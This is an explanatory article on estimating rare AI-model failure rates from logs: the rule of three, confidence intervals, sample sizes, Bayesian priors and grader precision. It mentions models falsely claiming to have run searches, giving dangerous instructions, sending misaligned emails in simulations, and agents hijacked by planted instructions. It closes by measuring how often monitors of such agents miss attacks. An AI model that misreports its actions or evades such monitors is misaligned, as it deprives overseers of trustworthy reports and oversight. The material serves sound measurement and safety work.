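# Telling Rare Events from Noise in the Behaviour of AI Models

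## What counts as a rare event, and what counts as noise

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text in reply to text. Companies also run them as agents, which use software tools to work through tasks in many steps. Occasionally a model does something its developer does not want, such as giving a user dangerous instructions or claiming to have run a search that it never ran. In current models, some of these failures occur only a few times in 100,000 replies. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers have to find, count and forecast them from records of what the model wrote.

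Much of this work relies on what statisticians call the rule of three. If we read N records and find no instance of a behaviour, we infer that it occurs in fewer than about 3 in N. This inference depends on four assumptions, any of which can fail: that everyone agrees what counts as one record, that the reader would have recognised the behaviour, that the records are independent of one another, and that they resemble the traffic the conclusion is about.

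### What a log contains and what to count

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses "log" to mean any record produced by using an AI system. A log can include the user's messages, the model's replies and written-out reasoning, its tool calls and their results, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes. An analyst can study a single message, a whole transcript or a population of transcripts.

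Before counting, the analyst has to decide whether an item is one model reply, one conversation, or one complete agent run. An event is an item that truly shows the behaviour in question. The rate, or prevalence, is the share of items in a stated population that are events.

The choice of what to count changes the rate, sometimes by a lot. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of the users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages did. For heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. The rates for users are higher because a user who sends many messages in a week has many chances to be counted, but is counted only once. These figures describe users' behaviour, but the same arithmetic applies to a model's.

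The share of conversations that contain an event depends on how the events cluster, as well as on the share of replies that are events. Suppose one reply in 100,000 is an event and every conversation has ten replies. If each event falls in a different conversation, one conversation in 10,000 contains an event. If every conversation with an event has one in all ten replies, only one conversation in 100,000 contains any.

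*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) shows more starkly how a rate depends on the unit counted, though the behaviour it measured was not rare. Models ran competing businesses in simulations and sent emails, 12.6% of which a classifier marked as misaligned. These emails appeared in 59 of the 79 agent runs (75%) and in all 20 simulations.

The population needs stating too. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) estimated misbehaviour rates per 100,000 replies in ChatGPT traffic, but it excluded business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so its rates describe only the remaining traffic. It can also be unclear whether a reply truly shows the behaviour. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether replies to distressed users were acceptable, the clinicians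 agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

### Which input arrives, and which reply the model samples

In each item, chance affects both which input the user sends and which of many possible replies the model gives. The reply varies because chatbots normally pick each next word at random, favouring likelier words.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the term elicitation probability for the second kind of chance, which is how often the model produces the behaviour when it answers the same input many times. The rate over a population is the average of these probabilities across the inputs that users send. Two populations of 10,000 equally common inputs each can have the same average even if their individual probabilities are very different.

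| | Concentrated risk | Spread risk |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that can produce the behaviour | 10 | 10,000 |
| Elicitation probability of each | 0.9 | 0.0009 |
| Rate over the population | 9 in 10,000 | 9 in 10,000 |
| Chance that an input which failed once fails on the next try | 90% | 0.09% |

An analyst who draws inputs at random and reads one reply to each cannot tell these populations apart, however many items the log holds. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the formal reason, a standard identity called the law of total variance:

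total variance = variance from the inputs + average variance from the replies.

For a single item, the total variance is 0.0009 × 0.9991 in both populations. Differences between inputs account for 90% of that variance when the risk is concentrated and none of it when the risk is spread evenly, and the rest comes from sampling the reply.

Sampling more replies per input reduces only the part of the variance that comes from the replies. When the risk is spread across inputs, ten replies to each of 1,000 inputs give as precise an estimate as one reply to each of 10,000. When the risk is concentrated in a few inputs, the estimate from 1,000 inputs has about nine times the variance of the estimate from 10,000, because a draw of 1,000 contains only one dangerous input on average, and often none. A developer can respond to concentrated risk by finding the ten bad inputs and training the model on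 them, but spread risk has no particular inputs to train on.

Jones and colleagues distinguish two measures for this reason. "Behavior frequency" is the share of inputs whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, it is 10 in 10,000 for the concentrated population and zero for the spread one. "Aggregate risk" is the chance of at least one event when the model answers each of n inputs once. Over 10,000 random inputs, it is more than 99.9% for both populations.

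Real models seem to carry a good deal of low-probability risk that a single reply will not reveal. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested models on 313 openly harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave one "greedy" reply to each, always choosing the most likely next word. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful reply. For Olmo-3-7B, another small model, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

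These requests are harmful by design, so the percentages are a poor guide to ordinary traffic. They may also include mistakes by the automated judge that labelled the replies. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, those mistakes alone would give 63% of the requests at least one "harmful" reply. The Olmo result implies that, if the judge's mistakes fell evenly across requests, it wrongly flagged at most about 2 in 100,000 of that model's replies. It is harder to know whether the judge erred as rarely on Llama's replies.

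### From a rate to a count, and back

Suppose a behaviour has a rate of one in a million, and a company's model handles a million conversations a day. That makes one event a day on average. The actual number on a given day follows the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of k events among n independent items that each have probability p of being one:

P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

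The mean is np, here 1,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1. When n is large and p is small, only their product matters. Writing λ for it, the simpler Poisson formula gives almost the same answer:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

With λ = 1, about 37% of days (e^(−1)) have no events, 37% have exactly one, and 26% have two or more. Angell and colleagues do this calculation in a footnote, treating the chance of at least one event as roughly equal to the expected number. That approximation works when the expected number is far below 1, but not here, where the expected number is 1 and the chance is 63%.

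"Rare" therefore means little without the number of items. A test of 1,000 conversations would miss this one-in-a-million behaviour 999 times out of 1,000, while a service with a billion daily conversations would produce it about 1,000 times a day. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* describes this gap between evaluations that cover thousands of examples and deployed models that may process billions of queries a day. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. Even in a simulated deployment of 1 million conversations, the expected number of failures is 0.1, and the chance of seeing any is just under 10%.

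The same multiplication turns modest rates into large numbers of people. In a 2026 study of 1.5 million conversations with its Claude chatbot, Anthropic looked for severe "disempowerment potential", where the AI's influence on a user's beliefs, values or actions has fundamentally compromised the user's judgement. It appeared in roughly one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 conversations, depending on the domain. The Decoder, a news site, reported a rate of about 1 in 1,300 for distortion of the user's sense of reality, or some 76,000 conversations a day at ChatGPT's scale. The daily figure implies about 100 million conversations a day and applies a rate from Claude's users to ChatGPT's, so only its order of magnitude deserves much trust.

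Analysts usually have to estimate a rate from a count, and they use a confidence interval to show the uncertainty. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, over many repeated samples, produces ranges containing the true rate at least 95% of the time (or close to it, for approximate methods). Ten events in 10,000 items give an estimate of 10 per 10,000, with an exact binomial interval from 4.8 to 18 per 10,000. (Angell and colleagues use this example, but a misprint makes their upper limit ten times too small.) The upper limit is nearly four times the lower one, even though the sample looks decent. The interval is this wide because the standard deviation of a Poisson distribution is the square root of its mean, so a count of about 10 typically varies by about 3. Relative precision depends on the number of events, so a log of 10,000 items with ten events is a small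 sample for this purpose.

### Four kinds of noise

Noise is anything that moves an analyst's count away from the true rate or makes a pattern appear where there is none. A real event is not noise, however rare it is. One conversation in which a model really helped a user plan an attack shows that the rate of such help is above zero.

One kind of noise is sampling chance, which the binomial distribution describes. Two analysts who draw different samples from the same log will get different counts, and both of their estimates will get closer to the log's true rate if they read more of it.

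Grader errors do not shrink that way. A grader is the person, simple classifier or language model that labels each item as an event or a non-event. A language model used this way is also called an "autograder" or "LLM-as-a-judge". A flag is an item that the grader labels as an event. Sensitivity (or recall) is the share of true events that the grader flags, so a grader that catches 90 out of 100 events has a sensitivity of 0.90. The false-positive rate is the share of non-events that it flags, so 10 wrong flags among 10,000 harmless items make a rate of 0.1%. Precision, the share of flags that are true events, depends on sensitivity, the false-positive rate and how common the behaviour is.

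OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on the reported numbers when events are this rare. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless message in 10,000 could produce OpenAI's own figure of 0.01% of messages without a single true case. It is also hard to show that a grader is accurate enough. In the *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* study, the classifier agreed with a human's labels on 92% of a 50-email check set, and the same person had written the definitions. Fifty emails may be enough for a behaviour that appears in one email out of eight, but they are too few to distinguish a false-positive rate of 0.1% from one of 1%, since the expected number of wrong flags is below one in both cases.

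The binomial formula assumes that items are independent and share one fixed probability, which is seldom true of logs. One user who repeats the same request forty times in an afternoon can add forty events to a log, but those events are evidence about only one user. Rates also change over time. In their ChatGPT data, Williams and colleagues found that a behaviour's rate often varied more within the life of one model than it changed from that model to the next. The model alone may not be the cause of these changes, because OpenAI also updates the standing instructions it gives its models. Whatever the cause, a sample from one week may be a poor guide to the following month.

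The last kind comes from looking in many places. In the classic example, from MathWorld's *Law of Truly Large Numbers*, if a one-in-a-million event counts as surprising, close to 100,000 surprising events should happen in the United States each year. (That fits about 250 million people with one chance each per day.) Someone who collects only the surprises can therefore gather many of them without discovering anything. Similarly, a log analyst who tracks 20 behaviours and raises an alarm whenever a change looks significant at the 5% level should expect an average of one false alarm per comparison of two models, even if nothing has changed. If the 20 tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

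### A log with thirty events in it

A hypothetical log contains 1,000,000 conversations, each counted as one item. Thirty of them are true events, a rate of 3 per 100,000. This is a realistic rate, since Williams and colleagues measured 3.7 per 100,000 for self-harm content from GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT, though their item was the final reply. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.1% labels every conversation. The analyst knows only which conversations the grader flagged, not how many true events there are or which conversations they are.

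## How many items must be read

An analyst who reads 10,000 randomly chosen conversations from that log should expect to find 0.3 events, and about 74% of the time will find none. A clean sample like this doesn't prove that the behaviour never happens. It does count against high rates, because 10,000 clean conversations would be very unlikely if the behaviour were common. The argument from a clean log has five premises:

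1. The items are independent of one another, and each has the same chance of being an event.
2. The grader would have flagged an event if there had been one.
3. The analyst named the behaviour and fixed the number of items before looking.
4. The future use that the conclusion is about resembles the sample.
5. None of the n items was an event.

The rate is then below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For the 10,000 conversations, the bound is 3 in 10,000, which is correct, although the log's true rate is a tenth of that.

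The third premise matters because an analyst who restarts the count after every event will eventually get a run of any length without an event, whatever the rate. If the first four premises all hold, the remaining counting problem has exact answers.

### Where the 3 comes from

Call the rate θ. One item is not an event with probability 1 − θ, so n independent items are all clean with probability (1 − θ)^n. The upper bound is the rate at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

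(1 − θ)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − θ) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. When θ is small, ln(1 − θ) is almost exactly −θ, so

θ ≈ 2.996/n ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up. It becomes 4.6 for 99% confidence and 2.3 for 90%.

The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) uses it to calculate how many human-written documents an auditor must check to show that software for detecting AI-written text wrongly flags fewer than one in 1,000. The auditor needs 2,995 documents with no false alarms, compared with 3,000 under the rule of three. Even for small samples, the rule of three is only slightly too cautious. For 20 clean items it gives 15%, while the exact bound is 13.9%.

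*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits the result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to tests in which evaluators try to provoke harmful replies. AdvBench, a public benchmark of this kind, has 520 prompts. If a model answers all of them safely, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful replies is 0.57%, or roughly one in 174.

"95% confidence" means that if the rate were at or above the bound, a log of this length would come out clean at most 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this model's rate is below the bound, which would also depend on how plausible the different rates were before anyone looked. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* includes this warning next to its formula. The bound is also not an estimate of the rate, so a clean AdvBench run does not show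 that the model fails 0.57% of the time.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for evaluating AI systems, shows how to report a clean result. Its evaluator raised no false alarms on 20 components in a control condition. The paper reports an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate, compares it with a tolerance of 20% set in advance, and explicitly makes no claim that the evaluator has no false positives. With only 20 components, even a perfect result could not have met a tolerance of 10%.

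### When the log contains a few events

The same reasoning extends to logs in which the analyst has found some events. For K events among n items, the upper limit of the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, often called the exact interval, is the rate at which K or fewer events would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the lower limit is the rate at which K or more would. Because the interval divides its 5% between the two ends, its upper limit for a clean log is about 3.7/n instead of 3/n. Statistical software often reports the two-sided version by default, so two analysts can correctly get different bounds from the same clean log.

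Many published error bars use a simpler formula, which relies on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent observations roughly follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution:

K/n ± 1.96 × √[(K/n)(1 − K/n)/n]

With no events, the expression under the square root is zero, so the interval runs from zero to zero. By this formula, finding no events in a log of 20 items would prove that the behaviour is impossible. With one, two or three events, the lower limit is negative. For a sample of 10,000 items, the methods compare as follows, with every figure given per 10,000.

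| Events found | Normal 95% interval | Exact 95% interval | Jeffreys estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 3.7 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −1.0 to 3.0 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 1.5 |
| 3 | −0.4 to 6.4 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 3.8 to 16.2 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 10.5 |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals contain the true success rate. They simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions, with true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. Even at 100 questions, the normal formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

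Rare events are much harder to handle than the simulated cases. If logs are long enough to contain one event on average, 37% of them contain none, and for those the formula gives a zero-width interval that misses the true rate. Its "95%" intervals therefore contain the true rate only about 63% of the time. Coverage is just as low for a log of a million items if the expected number of events is still one.

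Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or another approximation, the Wilson interval, over Clopper–Pearson, which they consider wider than necessary. For a log with no events, the choice hardly matters, since the two-sided Wilson limit is about 3.8/n. With a few events, Clopper–Pearson is safer for a safety claim, because its intervals contain the true rate at least as often as their stated confidence level.

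The last column of the table gives a single best guess, (K + ½)/(n + 1), named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys. The obvious estimate, K/n, is zero for a clean log, so it forecasts no events in any number of future conversations. The Jeffreys estimate avoids this by adding half an event and half a non-event to the data. It is the average of the rates that remain plausible after the test, given a particular prior, which is a distribution describing how likely each rate seemed beforehand. For 10,000 clean items, it forecasts 50 events in the next million. Another conventional prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, gives (K + 1)/(n + 2) and forecasts 100. When K is zero, the analyst cannot tell from the data which estimate is better, so the Jeffreys figure is more useful as a placeholder than as a finding.

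A clean log also cannot establish a lower limit above zero for the rate. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests in which samples from a model contained no harmful output, so the Clopper–Pearson lower limit was zero. The result was compatible both with a model that could never produce the harm and with one that would produce it in a slightly longer test.

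### Four aims and what they cost

How many items an analyst must read depends on the question as well as the event's rate, θ. For rare events, the number is almost always a constant divided by θ, where the constant is the number of events the analyst should expect to see.

To have a 95% chance of containing at least one event, a sample must be large enough that the expected number of events is about 3. This is the rule of three, solved for the number of items instead of the event rate.

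One event proves that the behaviour exists but gives little idea of what sets it off, so an analyst looking for patterns might want ten. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least ten, the analyst must read enough items for the expected number to be 15.7. If the expected number is only ten, the chance is 54%.

Estimating the rate to within 20% requires reading far more items. Because a count of K events typically varies by about √K, the relative margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96/√K. Setting this equal to 0.2 gives K = (1.96/0.2)² = 96 events. Halving the margin to 10% would take four times as many, about 384.

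To test whether a new model misbehaves twice as often as an old one, enough items must be read to expect 23 events from the old model and, if the rate has doubled, 46 from the new one. The table assumes 80% power, meaning a real doubling would produce a statistically significant result four times out of five.

| Aim | Multiple of 1/θ | Rate of 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
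| See at least one event (95% probability) | 3 | 3,000 | 300,000 | 30 million |
| See at least ten events (95% probability) | 15.7 | 15,700 | 1.57 million | 157 million |
| Know the rate within 20% (95% confidence) | 96 | 96,000 | 9.6 million | 960 million |
| Detect a doubling (80% power), per model | 23 | 23,000 | 2.3 million | 230 million |

A person who reads one conversation a minute for eight hours a day would need a little over six working days to read 3,000 conversations, two and a half years to read 300,000, and 250 years to read 30 million. Software can read far more. The automated judge in Angell and colleagues' study labelled 3.13 million replies for one model, which is more than the number given in the table for detecting a doubling at 1 in 100,000. Even in a sample that large, a behaviour that occurs once in 10 million replies would probably not appear. The replies also answered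 only 313 requests, so they are a much smaller sample of what users might ask.

The log with thirty events is too short for the third aim, even though it holds a million conversations. A developer usually wants to know the model's rate in further traffic of the same kind, and the thirty events are only a sample for estimating that rate. If the analyst identified every event, they would know the log's own rate exactly, 30 per million, but the exact 95% interval for the rate in further traffic would still run from 20 to 43 per million.

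### Comparing two small rates

The 23 in the table comes from a standard formula. Suppose that two models have rates θ₁ and θ₂, and that an analyst reads n items from each. To detect the difference with 80% power, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, the analyst needs approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (θ₁ + θ₂) / (θ₂ − θ₁)²

The first bracket squared is 7.85. If θ₂ is twice θ₁, the remaining terms reduce to 3/θ₁, and n is 23.5/θ₁. Comparing the square roots of the two counts instead gives 22.9/θ₁, so "about 23" is a fair round figure, although an exact test needs a few more.

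Because the difference in the denominator is squared, small changes take far more items to detect than large ones. For a 20% increase, the multiple rises from 23 to about 430. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, that means 43 million items from each model. Developers will seldom have enough data to confirm that an update hasn't made a rare failure slightly more common.

An analyst who already has counts can also compare them with a simple exact test. If two logs are equally long and the two models have the same rate, each event is equally likely to have come from either model, like the toss of a fair coin. Suppose the old model produced 3 events in 100,000 items and the new one produced 8. The chance that 11 coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 8 to 3 is 23%, so the difference could easily be luck. The 95% interval for the ratio of the new rate to the old runs from 0.64 to about 16, so the new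 model's rate might be a third lower or many times higher.

A clean log can also be misleading. If the old model produced five events and the new one none, that isn't enough evidence to announce that the problem is fixed. If both models had the same event rate and equal numbers of items were read from each, all five events would come from the same model 6% of the time, the same chance as five coin tosses all landing the same way. This narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold, which six events against none would pass.

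Kaur asks how much a clean result should shift someone's opinion between two possible rates. If a model's rate is 1 in 1,000, it passes all 520 AdvBench prompts 59% of the time. If the rate is half that, it passes them all 77% of the time. A clean result therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by 0.59/0.77, or 0.77, which barely changes them. Kaur then supposes that no test can exceed 100,000 independent trials. For any rate below about 1.4 in 100,000, a clean result on such a test cannot double the odds that the true rate is half that high.

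Kaur argues that for common harms the position reverses, and a clean result carries more evidence than a single failure. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison can mislead because both results favour the lower rate. The 520 prompts should produce about five failures at a rate of 1 in 100, and about 2.6 at half that rate. One failure is fewer than expected at either rate, so it favours the lower one, and a clean result favours it more. Kaur notes in the body of the paper that a single failure now favours the lower rate, but the abstract says only that a clean result can outweigh a failure.

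### The reliability engineers' results

Engineers worked through these numbers for aircraft software decades before they were needed for chatbots. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites the rule for civil airliners, which required fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. The limit is this strict because fleets are large. At that rate, a thousand aircraft flying for thirty years would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure.

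*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test a system to that kind of standard. Its example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which means a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Testing one copy would take 1,141,550 years, on average, to produce one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 114 years.

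They then examined two ways of avoiding the wait. The first was to fix faults as they appeared and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one fix to 0.0008 after six. If that trend continued perfectly, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this method slows down because testers tend to find the frequent faults first. The remaining faults rarely appear, so removing them adds little to reliability. In one set of data on large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

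The second was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion. Knight and Leveson had tested that assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and found far more joint failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Without assuming independence, engineers would have to test whether joint failures are as rare as the target requires, which is the original problem. A developer who multiplies a model's rate of misbehaviour by the share that a separate monitor misses is also assuming independence.

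*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the RAND Corporation research institute, applies this calculation to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. At 50% confidence, which the report says the car industry sometimes uses for components, the distance would be about 64 million miles.

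Those figures assume a perfect record. To estimate a death rate of that size within 20%, the cars would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. To show with 80% power that they are 20% safer than human drivers, they would need 11 billion miles. That calculation assumes the human death rate is known. If researchers also had to estimate it from a sample of the same size, each sample would need about 25 billion miles.

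The same report found testing manageable for more common harms. Showing that the rate of reported injuries is no higher than that of human drivers would take 3.9 million failure-free miles, which the fleet could drive in two months. Whether testing is feasible therefore depends on the required rate. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. To avoid claims of extremely low failure rates, British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s did not allow safety analysts to assume that critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Analysts can support a claim of that rate with 30,000 failure-free tests.

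AI developers have one advantage over the engineers Butler and Finelli wrote about. An hour of flight control takes an hour to test, but a developer with enough computers can generate a million replies in parallel. The limit in the table is the number of items, which are getting cheaper to generate. Long agent runs are a partial exception, since each may take hours and count as only one item.

### Letting prior evidence do some of the work

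These calculations use only data from the test. A developer also knows how earlier models behaved, how the new one was trained and what safeguards surround it. In Bayesian statistics, the analyst expresses such knowledge as a prior distribution over possible rates, then updates it with the test results. The updated distribution, called the posterior, directly gives the probability that the rate is below a given limit.

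A very open-minded prior does not reduce the number of items that must be read. Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who starts by regarding all failure rates as equally likely. If a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, this observer should give it a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. To give even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer must already have seen a billion. The same reasoning applies to replies. After 10,000 clean replies, the chance that the next 10,000 will all be clean is 50% under this uniform prior and 71% under the Jeffreys prior. The chance that the next million will all be clean is about 1% under the uniform prior and 10% under the Jeffreys prior.

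A more confident prior shortens the required test, but the conclusion may then come entirely from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini asked what someone would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a system has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer has to start out believing that the chance is 45.8%, and the test raises that estimate only to 50%.

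Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, offer a compromise called conservative Bayesian inference. They argue that nobody can honestly specify a complete prior, and that filling in the missing parts for mathematical convenience is dangerous when the test contains few or no failures. An engineer might be able to defend a single statement, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000". Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method reports the most pessimistic conclusion that any of them gives.

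For a clean log, the worst case is easy to describe. Suppose that a developer wants to show that a rate is below p, and already has confidence c that it is no higher than some stricter goal ε. The most pessimistic prior puts probability c on a rate of exactly ε and all the rest just above p. After n clean items, the odds that the rate is below p are

c/(1 − c) × e^(n(p − ε))

Take p as 1 in 100,000 and ε as 1 in a million. The number of clean items required for a posterior probability of 95% then depends on c:

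| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 in a million | Clean items required |
|---|---|
| 10% | 571,000 |
| 50% | 327,000 |
| 80% | 173,000 |
| 95% | 0 |

The rule of three requires 300,000. Prior confidence of 80% therefore reduces the testing by over 40%, while a developer who starts at 50% has to test slightly more than under the rule of three. In the last row, the developer does not need to test at all. Conservative inference is still open to the objection, but it makes the disagreement easier to locate, because critics can argue about c instead of the shape of a curve.

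Zhao and colleagues suggest basing c on how many similar systems that passed similar checks later turned out to be sound. Littlewood and Strigini had already shown that a short record of this kind supports only limited confidence. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer had no opinion beforehand, the chance that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). This chance is 92% after ten successes and reaches 95% after eighteen. Each past system must also have been in use long enough to show that it met the target, and the new system must resemble the past ones. AI developers change their training methods from one model to the next, so that resemblance is hard to assume.

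*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) points out that whether a prior is conservative depends on the claim and on what the test has shown. A prior that is pessimistic about one quantity can be too optimistic about another, so an analyst cannot use one "safe" prior for everything.

A longer clean log can even reduce confidence if the analyst doubts the first premise, that items are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that when prior evidence is weak, a cautious assessor should eventually become less confident as failure-free runs accumulate. For example, suppose a system is either good, with independent failures once in a million runs, or bad, with a 50% chance of passing every test and a 50% chance of failing every one. Ten million clean runs would be evidence that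 the system is bad, because a good system would produce such a record only about once in 22,000 tries, whereas a bad one would produce it half the time.

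## When most flags are false

The rule of three assumes that the grader flags any event in the sample. Real graders miss some events and flag some harmless items. Suppose the analyst who drew 10,000 conversations from the log with thirty events passes them to the hypothetical grader, with its sensitivity of 0.90 and false-positive rate of 0.1%. The analyst should expect about ten false flags and 0.27 true ones, and the chance of getting no flags is about 1 in 29,000. Even if the behaviour never occurs, this grader will almost never return a sample with no flags, which the rule requires, so someone has to work out which flags are real.

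### Precision depends on the rate

In the full log of a million conversations, the grader flags 27 of the 30 events and about 1,000 of the 999,970 non-events. Only 27 of its roughly 1,027 flags are correct, a precision of 2.6%. An analyst who treated the share of conversations flagged as the event rate would report about 103 events per 100,000 conversations instead of the true figure of 3.

For a rate θ, a sensitivity s and a false-positive rate f, the formula is

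precision = θs / [θs + (1 − θ)f]

The reason precision is so low is easier to see in odds. The ratio of true flags to false ones is

θ/(1 − θ) × s/f

For this grader s/f is 900, so a flag multiplies the odds of an event by 900. That is strong evidence, but the odds were only 3 to 100,000 before the flag, so they are only 27 to 1,000 after it. The same grader does very well on common behaviours.

| Rate of the behaviour | Precision of the same grader |
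|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% |
| 3 in 100,000 | 2.6% |
| 1 in a million | 0.09% |

Catching more events barely improves precision. In the running example, raising the sensitivity to 1 would raise precision from 2.6% to 2.9%. With the sensitivity unchanged, cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth would raise precision to 21%. For half of the flags to be true, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 27 in a million, which is the rate of the behaviour multiplied by the sensitivity.

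Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The grader labels 99.90% of the conversations correctly, but a grader that never flagged anything would label 99.997% of them correctly.

Axelsson made this argument early on for computer security, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). Software that detects break-ins examines a great deal of harmless activity for every attack, so even a small false-positive rate makes most of its alerts false. The fallacy is judging an alert by the detector's accuracy and ignoring how rare attacks are.

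### Detectors for hijacked agents

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) measured this effect for AI agents in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. An agent that reads emails or web pages may follow instructions that an attacker has planted there. A detector scores the record of a finished run and sends it to a human analyst if the score passes a threshold. The researchers audited eleven published evaluations of such detectors. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

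The researchers' main test used AgentDrift, a public collection of synthetic agent runs. The test pool held 831 attacked runs and 825 harmless ones. One detector, a logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier), used counts of the tools the agent called and ten features of the agent's behaviour, such as run length. They set the detector's threshold so that it flagged 80% of the attacked runs in the training data.

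This detector had an AUROC of 0.879. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen attacked run higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because each comparison uses one run of each kind, AUROC does not depend on how common attacks are.

The detector's precision, the share of its flags that are true, depends on how common attacks are. In the test pool, where half of the runs were attacks, about 80% of its flags would be true. If 2% of runs were attacks, its precision would be 0.076, or about 12 false flags for every true one. At 0.1%, it would be 0.0040, or one true flag in 250. The researchers calculated that last figure from the formula because their test pool was too small to measure precision at such a low rate.

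The other detectors in the table did little better at low attack rates. AlignmentCheck is a published set of instructions for a language model to judge whether each of an agent's actions serves the user's request. The final column shows the result of applying the precision formula to the measured error rates.

| Detector, tested on AgentDrift | AUROC | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% | Precision at 0.1% |
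|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.879 | 0.771 | 0.192 | 0.076 | 0.0040 |
| Neural network reading the order of tool calls | 0.936 | 0.682 | 0.045 | 0.238 | 0.015 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 0.847 | 0.221 | 0.073 | 0.0038 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 0.874 | 0.313 | 0.054 | 0.0028 |

A detector's false-positive rate also depends on which harmless runs it is given. AgentDrift includes "hard negatives", harmless runs that are easily mistaken for attacks. The logistic regression flagged 11.8% of the ordinary harmless runs and 38.7% of the hard ones. At a 2% attack rate, its precision was 0.117 against ordinary runs alone, 0.076 against the mixture in the test pool and 0.039 against hard negatives alone. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that the mix of negatives matters as much as prevalence. Going from all ordinary runs to all hard ones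 lowered precision as much as cutting the attack rate from 2% to about 0.6% would. Their conclusion is fair for the attack rates they studied, 1% to 10%, but rates of model misbehaviour can differ by factors of thousands, and then prevalence matters more.

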